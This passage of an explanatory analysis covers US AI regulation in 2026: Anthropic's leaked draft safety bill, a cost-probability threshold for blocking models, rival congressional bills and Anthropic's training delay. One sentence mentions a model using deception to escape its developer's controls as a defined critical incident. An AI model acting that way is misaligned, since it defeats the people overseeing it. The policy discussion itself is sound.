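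The two limits are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths at $13 million a life come to $650 million. But the draft, as reported, gives no minimum probability, and the threshold rule shows why one matters. Suppose blocking a leading model for a month would cost its maker and users $500 million and completely prevent the harm. Blocking it would make sense only if the chance of harm exceeded 50% for a $1 billion harm, or 0.5% for a $100 billion harm. A judge would have to decide whether a one-in-200 chance counts as a foreseeable, imminent risk, and the word "imminent" suggests that it might not.

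The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that the leading companies have disclosed no incident that caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government might still have been able to use the power, because the condition concerns future risk, but it would usually have to rely on capability tests and near misses.

The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. In its definitions, Anthropic sets a lower bar for a critical safety incident. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would qualify even if no one were injured. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls would also qualify if it happened outside a test designed to elicit it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the threshold rule, a report should require less evidence than a ban because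 a report is far less burdensome.

Safety advocates were still angry, arguing that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The June suspension helps explain their objection. Export controls halted access to Anthropic's models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Under the draft, officials would have to persuade a judge before suspending a model, and every other federal agency would be barred from suspending one. Anthropic had argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government needed more power to block dangerous models than existing law gave it, but also that the rules should prevent government overreach.

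By early December Congress had stronger proposals before it. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. None had passed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

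### How long a delay is worth having

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei called it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

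Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues again that the size of the risk depends on people's choices. If he is right, *p* in the threshold rule depends partly on the measures under discussion, and an assessor must estimate it both with and without them. He also wants the law to set a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, for 60 to 90 days a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. He would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no values for those thresholds.

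*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, replies that nobody outside Anthropic can check that a pause took place, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that the schedule probably changed, because the company's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The disclosure is better evidence than a promise, but it does not show that the delay made anyone safer.

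Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, makes the opposite complaint in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. His proposal is far more burdensome than Anthropic's delay, so justifying it by the threshold rule requires a high probability of harm, an enormous loss or good evidence that the pause would work. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

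Laws also take time to come into force. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take effect only after 18 months. Lawmakers in 2027 would therefore be writing standards for models that nobody could test until 2028. If the length of task that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in those 18 months.
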